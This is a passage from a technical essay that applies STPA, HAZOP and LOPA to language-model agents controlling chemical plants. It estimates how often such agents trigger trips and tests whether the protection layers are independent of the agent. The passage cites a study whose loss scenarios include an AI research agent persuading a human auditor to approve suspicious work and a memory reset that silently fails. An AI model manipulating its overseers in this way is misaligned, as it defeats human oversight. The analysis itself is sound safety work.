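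The last step in STPA is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a correct command would have no effect. Many depend on the process model, the controller's internal picture of the plant. If that picture is wrong, a controller with sound logic can still give the wrong command. Leveson points out that the operators who added heat at Moerdijk had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising.

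In ordinary control software, the process model consists of variables that an engineer can inspect. A language-model agent's process model consists of the plant summary, the stored facts about the equipment and whatever the language model learned in training. The analyst can read the summary and the stored facts, but not what the language model learned in training.

### The reflux drum again

For the agent that manages the reflux drum, the losses are injury, escaped flammable liquid and lost production. The hazards are an overfull drum, an empty drum, and a leaking drum in a plant that keeps running. In the drawing, the agent sends commands through the validator to the basic controllers and pumps. The operator can command the same equipment directly, and the interlocks act by themselves. An illustrative table of unsafe control actions, including the shutdown command that the agent ought to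 have, might look like this:

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change level setpoint | Setpoint stays at 40 kmol while the distillate pump is failing | Agent lowers the setpoint of a leaking drum | Agent raises the level before the spare pump delivers liquid | Temporary setpoint remains after the reason for it has gone |
| Cut throughput | Liquid keeps arriving faster than the pumps can remove it | Agent cuts throughput during a leak, so the drum empties sooner | Cut takes effect when the level is already falling | Cut outlasts the fault and the drum slowly empties |
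| Start spare pump | Spare stays off after the duty pump stops | Agent starts the spare of the wrong pair | Agent starts the spare before anyone opens its inlet valve | Both pumps keep running after the duty pump recovers |
| Shut down | Plant runs on through a leak | Agent shuts down for a disturbance that would correct itself | Shutdown begins after tonnes of liquid have escaped | Agent abandons the shutdown halfway |

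All ten rows of the HAZOP worksheet for this agent reappear in the STPA. Six of them, such as the wrong spare pump and the late command, are unsafe control actions. The other four (the stale level reading, the missing pump states, the mistaken diagnosis and the unconfirmed flow) appear in the fourth step as reasons for an unsafe action. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because an analyst who has seen the worksheet will fill in the STPA table with it in mind.

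The last column is mostly new to HAZOP. An STPA analyst has to consider what happens if a throughput cut lasts too long, and so would have questioned the repeated cuts that emptied the drum in OperAItor. A HAZOP team can easily cover this by adding duration to its list of parameters.

A false picture of the plant is harder to borrow. Suppose the drum leaks at 50 kmol an hour, half the benchmark's rate. The level controller reduces the distillate flow D until the drum is in balance again:

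D = C − R − L = 153.2 − 80.0 − 50.0 = 23.2 kmol an hour

The level then stays at its setpoint of 28 kmol while about 2.9 tonnes of flammable liquid escape every hour. The sensor reads correctly, the controller works as designed, the pumps run, and no level alarm sounds.

The agent receives data showing a steady drum level and a low product flow. If it assumes that a steady level means no liquid is being lost, it will look for the trouble elsewhere. It might lower the setpoint to 16 kmol, which the original limits allow, to raise the product flow. With distillate leaving at the normal rate, the extra 12 kmol lasts about 14 minutes, so a check after five minutes shows an apparent recovery. The flow then falls back to 23.2, and the drum is only 5.4 kmol above its low-level trip.

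The HAZOP worksheet includes an agent that mistakes a leak for poor level control, but that row begins with a falling level and relies on the low-level alarm and trip. Neither would activate while the controller holds the level at 28 kmol. The remedy is to give the agent the value of C − R − D, which should be close to zero when the level is steady but is 50 here. A good HAZOP team might have reached the same conclusion from "less distillate flow" in its study of the drum. STPA makes this more likely because the analyst has to write down the agent's model of the process and what feedback would correct it.

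Another scenario involves two controllers, the agent and the operator. The distillate pump stops, the validator refuses the agent's command to start the spare, and the agent calls the operator. The operator sees that the agent is already dealing with the pump and lets the agent finish. Both have followed their instructions, but the spare stays off and the drum reaches its high-level trip in 14 minutes. The HAZOP worksheet lists the operator's response as a safeguard against an unattended pump failure.

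### Side-by-side comparisons

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that many compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners. Leveson's preferred example is the fertiliser plant where a HAZOP with 436 actions missed the seal-gas valve. An STPA team later studied the same section using only information from before start-up, without knowing about the fire. The team found the missing valve action with less than half the people and time. According to the researchers, the HAZOP had also given too little attention to missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, and conflicting commands from several controllers.

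This is a good result for STPA, but the comparison favored it. The HAZOP had already missed the hazard when the STPA team began, so STPA could not do worse on that hazard. A second HAZOP team that, like the STPA team, didn't know about the fire might also have found the valve. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the method and how much from analyzing the system a second time.

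*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares STPA and HAZOP without starting from a hazard that either method was known to have missed. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP to the same design for driverless container carriers that share roads with trucks and people. The two analyses took a similar amount of time and produced mostly similar scenarios, including late commands and commands in the wrong order. STPA helped more with finding hazards in a system that works as designed and with checking whether a command had been carried out, but it required a much deeper understanding of the method. These findings are the participants' impressions and are not based on a count of scenarios.

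*System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, by Rodríguez and Díaz, is the study closest to a chemical plant's own equipment and consists of three worked examples. Rodríguez and Díaz found that "given" and "not given" were too coarse for a valve that can be partly open, so they added "more" and "less", which are HAZOP guide words. They then tabulated every combination of valve states and surrounding conditions. For a polymerisation reactor with one cooling valve and two feeds, each in one of four states, this gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rows. Of these, 18 are hazardous, and all 18 describe too little cooling while both feeds are flowing.

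A HAZOP of the cooling line would find the same danger under "no flow". Rodríguez and Díaz argue that a safety system could close the feeds when cooling fails, because the rows of their table without one of the feeds are safe. But the table treats a closed feed as an absent reactant. In a real batch reactor, material already in the vessel can go on reacting after the feed stops, as it did in Kletz's reactor after the catalyst went in. STPA did not correct this error in the analysts' own model of the process.

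Rodríguez and Díaz's third example is an oil vaporiser from the HAZOP standard. Their STPA table had 27 rows after they removed the cases that did not apply and those in which the interlock did not act, which are all unsafe. The analysis led to one of the standard's main recommendations, an alarm for low oil flow, but it did not include water in the oil, which the HAZOP had found under the guide word "other than". Rodríguez and Díaz explain that an analyst could add water as a new hazard, but would have to think of it first. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in Leveson and John Thomas's STPA Handbook that, in all comparisons, STPA has found every scenario the older methods found and more. Heikkilä and colleagues, who report the claim, note that the Handbook gives no direct references for it.

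### Four methods in a mining workshop

A University of Queensland project tested STPA on people who run automated equipment. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from industry. The subjects were driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face, and a coal preparation plant under remote control. HAZOP was not one of the four methods. The participants used preliminary hazard analysis, which is a guided discussion; failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which starts from component failures; STPA; and SAfER, which examines how people choose what to do. They rated each method from 1 to 5 afterwards:

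| Method | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The differences in effectiveness are too small to mean much. Nobody collected ratings after the truck workshop, so no more than nine people answered any question. Each method had 75 minutes, and STPA always came last, when participants were tired but had already discussed the same equipment for most of the day. Hassall and colleagues say that all methods identified similar information. The low score for ease of learning is more believable because it matches what Heikkilä and colleagues experienced.

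At the coal plant, participants using STPA found a new and easily corrected cause of a danger they had also identified with other methods. Trucks tip raw coal into a bin, and people sometimes have to work underneath it. With both preliminary hazard analysis and FMECA, participants recorded the danger of rocks falling on someone below. With STPA, they considered the command to isolate the area and found that somebody could isolate the wrong part, because people at the site used the name "ROM" (run of mine) for more than one thing.

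### STPA applied to AI agents

Published STPA studies of AI agents come from outside the process industries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a language-model agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, focuses on one of each, and traces each of four unsafe control actions to a loss scenario. In one scenario, the surrounding software orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact and no feedback reveals this, much like a pump that runs without moving any liquid. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work.

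The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes that an earlier safety argument for the same system had not spelled out. However, that argument was only a sketch, and Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed these causes.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts for the fourth step. The prompts connect characteristics of AI to each part of a control loop: the decision rule, the process model, the controlled process, the sensors, the actuators and the delays. The one worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple loop during operation, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several agents, or with people and AI sharing control, for later work. The prompts therefore don't cover a plant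 where an operator and an agent can both start the same pump. Neither paper compares its scenarios with recorded failures or with a HAZOP.

### Long lists and missing frequencies

STPA can produce long lists of scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that 20 commands can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, because each command can be unsafe in four ways and each unsafe action can have four types of scenario. Each new command adds at most 16 scenarios, so the growth is proportional, not exponential as they describe it. Alhazmi's agent has 16 commands if each setpoint counts once and shutdown is included, which makes up to 256 scenarios. At half an hour each, all 256 would take 128 hours.

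Tables of combinations, like those of Rodríguez and Díaz, grow exponentially. Their second reactor has five controllers with three states each, so it needs 3⁵ = 243 rows, and a sixth controller would triple that. For the reflux drum, the agent can raise, lower or leave the setpoint, cut throughput or not, and start or not start each of the two spare pumps, which makes 24 combinations. The drum can be low, normal or high, and leaking or sound, with each of the two duty pumps running or stopped, which makes another 24. The full table therefore has 24 × 24 = 576 rows. A computer could fill in most of them from the drum's mass balance, but there are too many to work through in a meeting.

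STPA does not solve the problem of sequences either. Its "wrong order" category would cover the Tennessee Eastman run in which the agent switched on the composition loops too late, provided that somebody thought of that pair of actions. With 24 choices, there are 24 × 23 = 552 ordered pairs of different actions, which would take 46 hours to discuss at five minutes each. To anticipate that the stripper would drain after five permitted actions, the team would have to consider sequences of five, which the category does not list.

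STPA also gives no frequencies, because Leveson deliberately defines risk by how well the controls enforce safe limits and leaves out probability. HAZOP gives no frequencies either, but a typical row has a single cause, such as a failed sensor, that an analyst can use directly as the initiating event in a LOPA. The hidden leak requires a small hole, a controller that compensates for it and a wrong rule in the agent's model of the plant. It is not obvious which of these is the initiating event, or how often the agent would apply the wrong rule.

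### Using STPA to choose the nodes

A company with an experienced HAZOP team can use STPA to decide what that team should examine. Drawing the control structure takes much less work than writing a full set of loss scenarios, and it shows parts that are easily left off a drawing of the agent's decision: the validator, the operator's parallel route to the pumps, and the code that takes over when the connection to the model fails. In a control structure for Kletz's reactor, the computer would have been a box with arrows to the cooling valve, making it harder for the team to treat the computer as outside its job.

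The team can then start from each hazard and mark every command that affects it. For an overfull stripper, this gives a list of moves to study together, including some that engineers intended for other vessels. The marked commands become the HAZOP nodes, and the guide words add detail that the four STPA categories lack. With the categories alone, an analyst could write "wrong setpoint" and move on. With "more" and "less", the analyst has to ask how much is too much, which leads to the range of 27 to 33 kmol for the drum. "Other than" leads back to the case of water in the oil. Full loss scenarios are worth writing for the few commands where a false picture of the process could defeat several safeguards, such as any change to the level setpoint during a possible leak.

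Hassall and colleagues recommend a similar combination for mines. They would start with the STPA drawing, continue with a traditional method, and add questions about how people make decisions. They did not test this combination. A trial would have to measure the hours spent as well as the hazards found, because the combination is only useful if the drawing saves the HAZOP team more time than it takes to make.

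## How often should an analyst assume that the agent starts an accident sequence?

A LOPA needs a frequency for the initiating event. Language-model agents have no failure records comparable to those for pumps and control loops, so the analyst has to estimate a frequency, assume one, or arrange the plant so that the frequency matters less.

### A conventional calculation

The LOPA formula is

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

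where each PFD is the probability of failure on demand of one independent protection layer. The result is rough. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) classes the method as semi-quantitative. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, promise no more than an order of magnitude, and Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook.

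Suppose the pressure controller on the isopropanol reactor fails once in ten years (0.1 times a year) and closes the hydrogen vent. The figures for the high-pressure trip come from King's example in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*. The trip develops a dangerous fault once in 25 years (0.04 times a year), and technicians test it every year, so a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. This gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. High pressure then gets past the trip 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 reduces this to 0.00002 times a year, or once in 50,000 years.

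This design passes if the company tolerates one burst reactor in 10,000 years, but it fails if the relief valve has an ordinary isolation valve next to it. Bridges and colleagues report that companies found a probability of about 1% to 4% that such an isolation valve had wrongly been left closed, even though it was tagged to stay open. Until a site proves it does better, its analysts should use a failure probability of 0.1 for the relief valve, which makes the accident ten times as frequent.

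### Credit for ordinary control

Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, an analyst may not assume that dangerous failures of the basic process control system start accident sequences less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is 0.088 times a year, which companies round to 0.1.

Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the US committee on the subject since 1994, calls the figure very pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. Marszal still defends it, because plants control changes to these loops loosely and an operator can switch one to manual control without formal review. An analyst who wants to claim a lower frequency has to treat the loop as a safety-critical controller, which engineers must design, test and maintain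 under the full standard.

An analyst has no good reason to assume a lower frequency for an agent that sits above the basic process control system than for the system itself. The agent depends on the same sensors and valves, and it adds its own mistakes to their failures, so the LOPA needs one line for the failed loop and another for the agent. Marszal's reason for pessimism also applies more strongly to an agent, because its job is to change settings. A company that rents its language model can hardly take the alternative, which is to design the agent as a safety-critical controller.

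The standard also limits the credit for protection. As Marszal explains in another Kenexis episode, an analyst may credit a protective function in the basic process control system with reducing the accident frequency by a factor of ten at most, and should give it no credit if the same equipment started the sequence. No more than two items in one accident sequence may run through that system. If the agent, the alarm and an automatic cut in production all use it, and the agent makes the mistake, the analyst can't count both the alarm and the cut.

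Analysts may assume that an agent starts an accident sequence 0.1 times a year simply because that is the usual figure. Chambers does this in a worksheet labelled conceptual, which assumes without derivation that drift causes the driverless factory vehicle to make a navigation error 0.1 times a year. Four protection layers reduce that to one collision in a million years, against a target of one in 100,000. Even with these layers, the vehicle would miss the target if it made the error more than once a year.

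### An estimate from the simulator

The Tennessee Eastman runs with four model configurations allow a first estimate. In one of the 60 episodes that needed no action, the agent tripped the plant. If a real plant has 12 such disturbances a year, which is an assumed number, the agent causes

12 × 1/60 = 0.2

demands a year on the safety system. A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act, so it becomes an accident only if the remaining layers fail.

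One event in 60 is very little evidence. The exact 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.04% to 8.9%, or roughly 0.005 to 1.1 demands a year. With the trip from the reactor example and no relief valve, the accident frequency would range from once in 10,000 years to more often than once in 50 years.

Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the episodes as 60 independent trials. Alhazmi's episodes share five scenarios and three models, with only the measurement noise changed between repeats. The estimate changes considerably with the way an analyst groups them:

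| Episodes counted | Harmful trips | Demands a year, with 12 disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 60 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.2 only | 1 in 15 | 0.8 |
| The other three configurations | 0 in 45 | None seen |
| Random feed variation only | 1 in 12 | 1.0 |
| The other four scenarios | 0 in 48 | None seen |

A company would install one model, not an average of four, and its plant would have its own mix of disturbances. One of the five scenarios has no disturbance. Every episode ends after 48 hours, so slower failures would not appear in the count.

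A confidence interval does not account for differences between the simulator and a real plant. Alhazmi's agents had exact forecasts and no faulty sensors, which probably makes the estimate too low. But the advanced control loops were initially off in the run that tripped, and a plant that normally runs with them on might tolerate more of the agent's mistakes.

The isopropanol study does not narrow the range. The plant stopped in 5 to 15 of 20 runs, depending on the model and the validator, and most of those faults would have stopped it anyway. Vyas and Mercangöz also count a run as a stop when the equations can't be solved numerically, even though no safety function has acted. An analyst would have to remove any such runs before treating stops as demands.

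The agent also prevents some demands. Alhazmi's study had another 60 episodes in which the basic controllers alone would have tripped the plant, and the agents let it trip in only one. Two such disturbances a year would cause two demands without an agent. With one, the observed rates give 2 × 1/60 + 0.2, or about 0.23 demands a year, where 0.2 is the rate of demands the agent itself causes. If the analyst credits the agent with only the standard's maximum factor of ten, the total is 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, still a fifth of the figure without an agent. This supports choosing the agent over basic control alone, but not over the advanced loops, which prevented all the trips and caused none.

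### How many tests would a better figure need?

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, or about 3/n. To claim that the agent causes a trip in fewer than 1 in 1,000 disturbances, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Even the conventional frequency of 0.1 a year is impractical to demonstrate from plant operation. With 12 disturbances a year, it requires p to be below 1 in 120, which would take about 360 trials without a failure to show. A real plant would need 30 years to provide those trials, and 250 years to provide 3,000.

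The annex on software testing in IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, contains the same arithmetic. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) reproduces a table from it, in which showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The reinforcement-learning controller at Yokkaichi has run for a little over four years without a problem caused by the model, according to its user. If that is correct, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/4 = 0.75 failures a year. This is probably the best operating record of any learned controller in the industry, but it does not support the default figure for an ordinary control loop.

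The agent should also be tested in quiet periods, when there is no disturbance to handle. Alhazmi's agents ran for 12 two-day episodes without a disturbance, 24 days in all, and none tripped the plant. That rules out only rates above 3/24 a day, or one trip every eight days. The estimate of 0.2 a year leaves out trips in quiet periods because it is based only on the number of disturbances, but the agent also makes a routine check every two hours all year.

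Simulated trials are cheap. At Alhazmi's costs, 3,000 episodes would come to about $7,000 with Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort and about $210 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The difficulty is finding 3,000 disturbances that differ in ways that matter and occur in realistic proportions, because running the same five scenarios 600 times each would give a precise answer only about those five.

### Random and systematic failure

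A valve fails at random in the sense that corrosion and wear affect nominally identical valves at different times. Engineers can count the failures in a large population and expect a similar rate next year. Software does not wear out. Its defects are there from the start, and it fails whenever circumstances expose one, which engineers call systematic failure.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that statistics for random failure give false confidence when applied to software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Engineers start it on 1 March 2016, and by 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, but the next day it fails along with every other copy.

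The aviation software standard DO-178C sets levels of development rigour, but states that reaching a level does not establish a failure rate for the software. Developers have to show how they specified, reviewed and tested the program. The reasoning is that careful development removes defects, while a count of past successes doesn't show which defects remain. IEC 61508 also prescribes development measures but accepts statistical evidence alongside them.

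Ladkin defends the statistics, within limits, because a program may fail in a fixed way but nobody knows when the input that exposes the defect will arrive. Failures in service can therefore still be described by a probability. According to Ladkin, British engineers have successfully assessed the protection software of nuclear plants on this basis. The mathematics requires that every trial have the same chance of success and the same starting state, and that somebody notice every failure. It also applies only to the mix of inputs that the program received. Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier results.

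A language-model agent has both kinds of failure. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, list variability as a hazard of AI because the same input can produce different outputs. The agent may therefore have a failure rate in a given situation, but that rate depends on the situation. The agent that left the product off target did so in all three runs, and more runs with the same summary would only have repeated the mistake.

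Alhazmi ran each combination of model, scenario and noise once, so nobody can tell whether the stripper drained partly by chance or because the model has a fixed weakness. Repeating that episode 100 times with GLM-5.2 would cost about $67. If the model tripped the plant in 5 of those runs, the original trip was partly chance. Tripping it in 95 would show a fixed weakness, and the frequency to enter in the LOPA would be how often that kind of feed variation occurs.

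Development measures are only a partial substitute, because a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that meets it. They do work for the ordinary code around the model, such as the validator's fixed limits and the response to a lost connection. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warned that the dependability required of critical software often lies near or beyond the state of the art, and they were writing about programs that people could read.

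### More than one demand a year

The LOPA formula itself stops working if the agent causes too many demands. King shows this with the trip from the reactor example. At 100 demands a year, multiplying by the PFD of 0.02 gives two accidents a year, which is impossible because the trip develops a dangerous fault only once in 25 years. When demands are frequent, the next one exposes a fault long before the annual test. King's corrected formula for a single-channel trip is

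H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

where H is how often a demand gets past the trip, λ is the trip's rate of dangerous failure, D is the number of demands a year and T is the time between tests in years. For small D it gives the ordinary product, D × λT/2. For large D it levels off at λ.

| Demands a year | Example | Simple product | King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary control loop | 0.002 | 0.002 |
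| 0.2 | Estimate for the agent | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1.1 | Upper end of the interval | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| 12 | Agent fails at every disturbance | 0.24 | 0.040 |

IEC 61511 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. HSE adds that the usual PFD equations hold only if demands are also no more than twice as frequent as tests. In another episode, Kenexis calls the one-year threshold technically wrong and argues that the test frequency should decide. Under either criterion, the interval for the agent extends into the range where the equations may not hold, and the agent's demands add to those the safety system already gets from other causes.

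Moving from low to high demand changes the design of the safety system as well as the arithmetic. Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each level ten times stricter than the one below. In low-demand service, they judge a function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). In high-demand service, they may instead use its rate of dangerous failure per hour, and at SIL 2 the standard then requires equipment that still works after one fault, which it does not require at low demand. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give an example in which engineers keep using the PFD and a function with ten demands a year needs about 180 tests a year to meet a target of one accident in 100,000 years. They consider that many tests unrealistic and likely to wear out the equipment.

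### Choosing a figure

An analyst who wants a pessimistic default should assume once a year. The only available estimate is already twice 0.1 a year, and LOPA works in powers of ten, so the next figure up is 1, which is also close to the upper end of the interval. For the reactor, this gives 1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 accidents a year, twice what the company tolerates. Testing the trip every six months would halve its PFD and bring the result down to the limit. The default is crude but affordable, and it rightly requires anyone who wants a lower figure to justify it. Bridges and colleagues require written statistical support for any figure below the published ones, and they doubt that even 20 years at one site is always enough for a control loop.

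A stricter choice is to assume that the agent fails at every disturbance and size the other layers accordingly. With 12 demands a year, King's formula gives 0.04 a year, and multiplying by 0.01 for the relief valve gives 0.0004 accidents a year. To reach 0.0001, the company needs a trip that develops a dangerous fault once in 100 years instead of once in 25, which is still SIL 1. An analyst who mistakenly used the simple product would ask for a PFD of about 0.0008, or SIL 3, and spend a great deal of money unnecessarily.

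The great advantage of this choice is that the analyst doesn't have to judge how reliable the language model is. It works only if the other layers can detect the danger and the agent can't weaken them. For example, a better level trip wouldn't respond to a leaking drum whose controller holds the level steady. And if the agent did fail every month, the plant would trip every month, and each trip strains the equipment.

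Restricting the agent's authority reduces how often it starts an accident sequence. If the agent cannot change the reactor pressure setpoint, the analyst can delete the line for a wrong pressure setpoint, though not the lines for other moves that raise the pressure. Vyas and colleagues go further and recommend that the language model never hold execution authority, so that other software always carries out the action. This helps only to the extent that the other software can block bad actions.

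Test results alone would hardly show the benefit of a restriction. If Alhazmi's proposed gate against unneeded action had prevented the one harmful trip, the result would have been 0 in 60, which still has an upper bound of 5%, or 0.6 demands a year. The case for a restriction therefore has to rest on its design. The gate depends on a forecast and can be wrong when the forecast is, whereas the fixed setpoint range for the reflux drum depends only on the flows in and out.

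A company should therefore restrict the agent first and estimate frequencies only for the moves that remain. If one of those moves could kill someone, the company should assume that the agent fails at every disturbance, even if it then has to pay for a better trip system. For the other moves, once a year is a reasonable default. To find out whether that is too high, the plant should count unneeded interventions as well as trips. At the rates in Alhazmi's study, 12 disturbances a year would produce about eight unneeded interventions a year, but only one trip in five years.

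## Are the protection layers independent of the agent?

A company can accept worst-case assumptions about its agent only if the other protection layers still work when the agent is wrong. An analyst who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities assumes that they do, so if the plant uses an agent, somebody has to check this for each layer.

### Four tests for a protection layer

Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, take four tests from IEC 61511:

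- Specificity: the layer exists to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event.
- Independence: no common cause can disable it together with another layer that the analyst counts, and it does not depend on the initiating event.
- Dependability: its designers have dealt with systematic failures as well as random ones.
- Auditability: somebody can check regularly that it still works, usually with a test.

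A layer also has to be complete. Many of the studies that Chambers and Pearson discuss counted a level detector and its alarm as a layer, without mentioning who would respond or how the flow would stop.

Independence has an exact meaning in the arithmetic. The chance that layers A and B both fail is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance that B fails when A already has. A LOPA uses the plain P(B) instead. Suppose that a fraction β of A's failures has a cause that also disables B. Then

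P(B | A) = β + (1 − β) × P(B)

With β = 0.1, a layer's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 0.19, nearly twice as high, or from 0.01 to 0.109, about eleven times as high. The increase is greater for more reliable layers, and improving B alone cannot bring the probability below β. The formula also works if A is the initiating event, such as a mistake by the agent.

IEC 61511 allows a shared component if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layer, which in effect requires a very small β. Chambers and Pearson warn that this is difficult to demonstrate.

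### The driverless vehicle, recalculated

In the LOPA for the driverless factory vehicle, Chambers put a note on independence beside each of the four layers against a navigation error:

| Layer | PFD | Note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector inside the vehicle | 0.1 | May fail along with the AI if both learned from similar data |
| Operator's remote override | 0.1 | Depends on a person, who may be tired or slow |
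| Redundant collision avoidance using lidar (laser ranging) | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm make shared failures less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Hardware, independent of the AI software |

The result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one collision in a million years, which looks ten times better than the target.

However, the notes do not change the numbers. If the anomaly detector fails whenever the AI does, its probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 1 and the collision rate becomes one in 100,000 years, which only just meets the target. If the human override fails too, the rate becomes one in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

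That last figure is quite plausible. The emergency stop is independent of the AI software, but an operator has to press the button. If one person is responsible for both the override and the button, the two layers are effectively a single layer that fails one time in ten. Combined with the loss of the detector, this also gives one collision in 10,000 years.

Shared causes of failure would weaken the second lidar layer most, because it has the lowest failure probability. Chambers treats its sensor as a different kind from the AI's, but the vehicle in the case study already steers by cameras and lidar. If a tenth of the AI's errors come from something that also misleads the second lidar, perhaps a reflective surface, the layer's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.109. This change alone raises the estimate to 1.09 collisions in 100,000 years, slightly over the target.

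Chambers concludes that nobody can assume the layers are independent, and that AI failures can spread across software boundaries. Anyone who copies the worksheet's last column without the notes could be wrong by a factor of 100.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the explosion at a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, describes two safeguards that looked independent. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms. It also had a separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves.

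The gauge stuck at 3:05. The screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled, and none of the three alarms sounded because they all relied on the gauge. The switch did not work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

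The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or could fall into it.

A LOPA of Tank 912 might have assumed one gauge failure in ten years and a PFD of 0.01 for the switch, which gives one overfill in 1,000 years. But the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, a rate of about 50 times a year, and the PFD of the switch was close to 1. When the gauge stuck, the only protection left against an overfill was the attention of the supervisors, who noticed the problem on several occasions and reset the gauge or called the contractor.

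On a drawing, the gauge and the switch would have passed as independent. They were separate devices, and they failed for unrelated reasons. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site management, which kept no proper record of faults, was responsible for both. Neither contractor nor management caused both failures at once, but they allowed both to persist. Nobody looked at the two devices together, although the Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, and the disabled switch made it more dependent on the gauge.

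The switch also passed its periodic tests, in a sense, but the tests left it disabled. An agent's validator could be left disabled in the same way if an engineer sets it to record its decisions without enforcing them, for a trial or an upgrade, and forgets to change it back. The plant would look normal until the agent made its first bad proposal. A test of the validator therefore has to end by sending a forbidden command through the normal route and confirming that the validator rejects it.

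The control screen at Buncefield also had a red emergency stop button. It was meant to close all the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. A button for switching off an agent is also open to doubt until somebody has pressed it and watched how the plant responds.

### Errors in later studies of tank overfill

After the accident, the investigators recommended an automatic overfill system that was physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. Companies then used LOPA to decide how reliable that system had to be. According to a draft paper from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2008), regulators who reviewed a sample of the early assessments found some fundamental errors. The industry received detailed guidance in 2009, and the regulators asked for studies from the 50 British sites with similar tanks. Chambers and Pearson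 describe what was still wrong with them. Most of the errors have a close equivalent for an agent:

| Error in a tank study | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Counts the gauge's own alarm as a layer when a faulty gauge starts the sequence | Counts the agent's own fault detection as a layer when the agent starts the sequence |
| Multiplies 0.001 for one operator by 0.001 for a colleague who checks the level, to get one error in a million | Multiplies the error rate of a model by that of a second call to the same model |
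| Counts two alarms that both need the same valve to stop the flow | Counts two software checks that both act through one connection to the controllers |
| Uses low staffing twice, once for the chance that anyone is nearby and again for the chance of a death | Uses the validator twice, once in the agent's measured trip rate and again as a layer |

According to the guidance, a check by a second operator may not reduce the error probability at all. A second call to the same model is probably an even weaker check. In the OperAItor runs, the plant stopped slightly more often when a model judged its own plans, which gives no reason to credit such a check with reducing errors.

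The last row of the table shows the easiest mistake to make. The previous section's estimate of 0.2 demands a year came from Alhazmi's runs, and the validator was active in all of them. An analyst who multiplies that estimate by 0.1 to account for the validator counts the validator twice. To count it once, the analyst would need the trip rate of the same agent without a validator.

### An attack on the safety system

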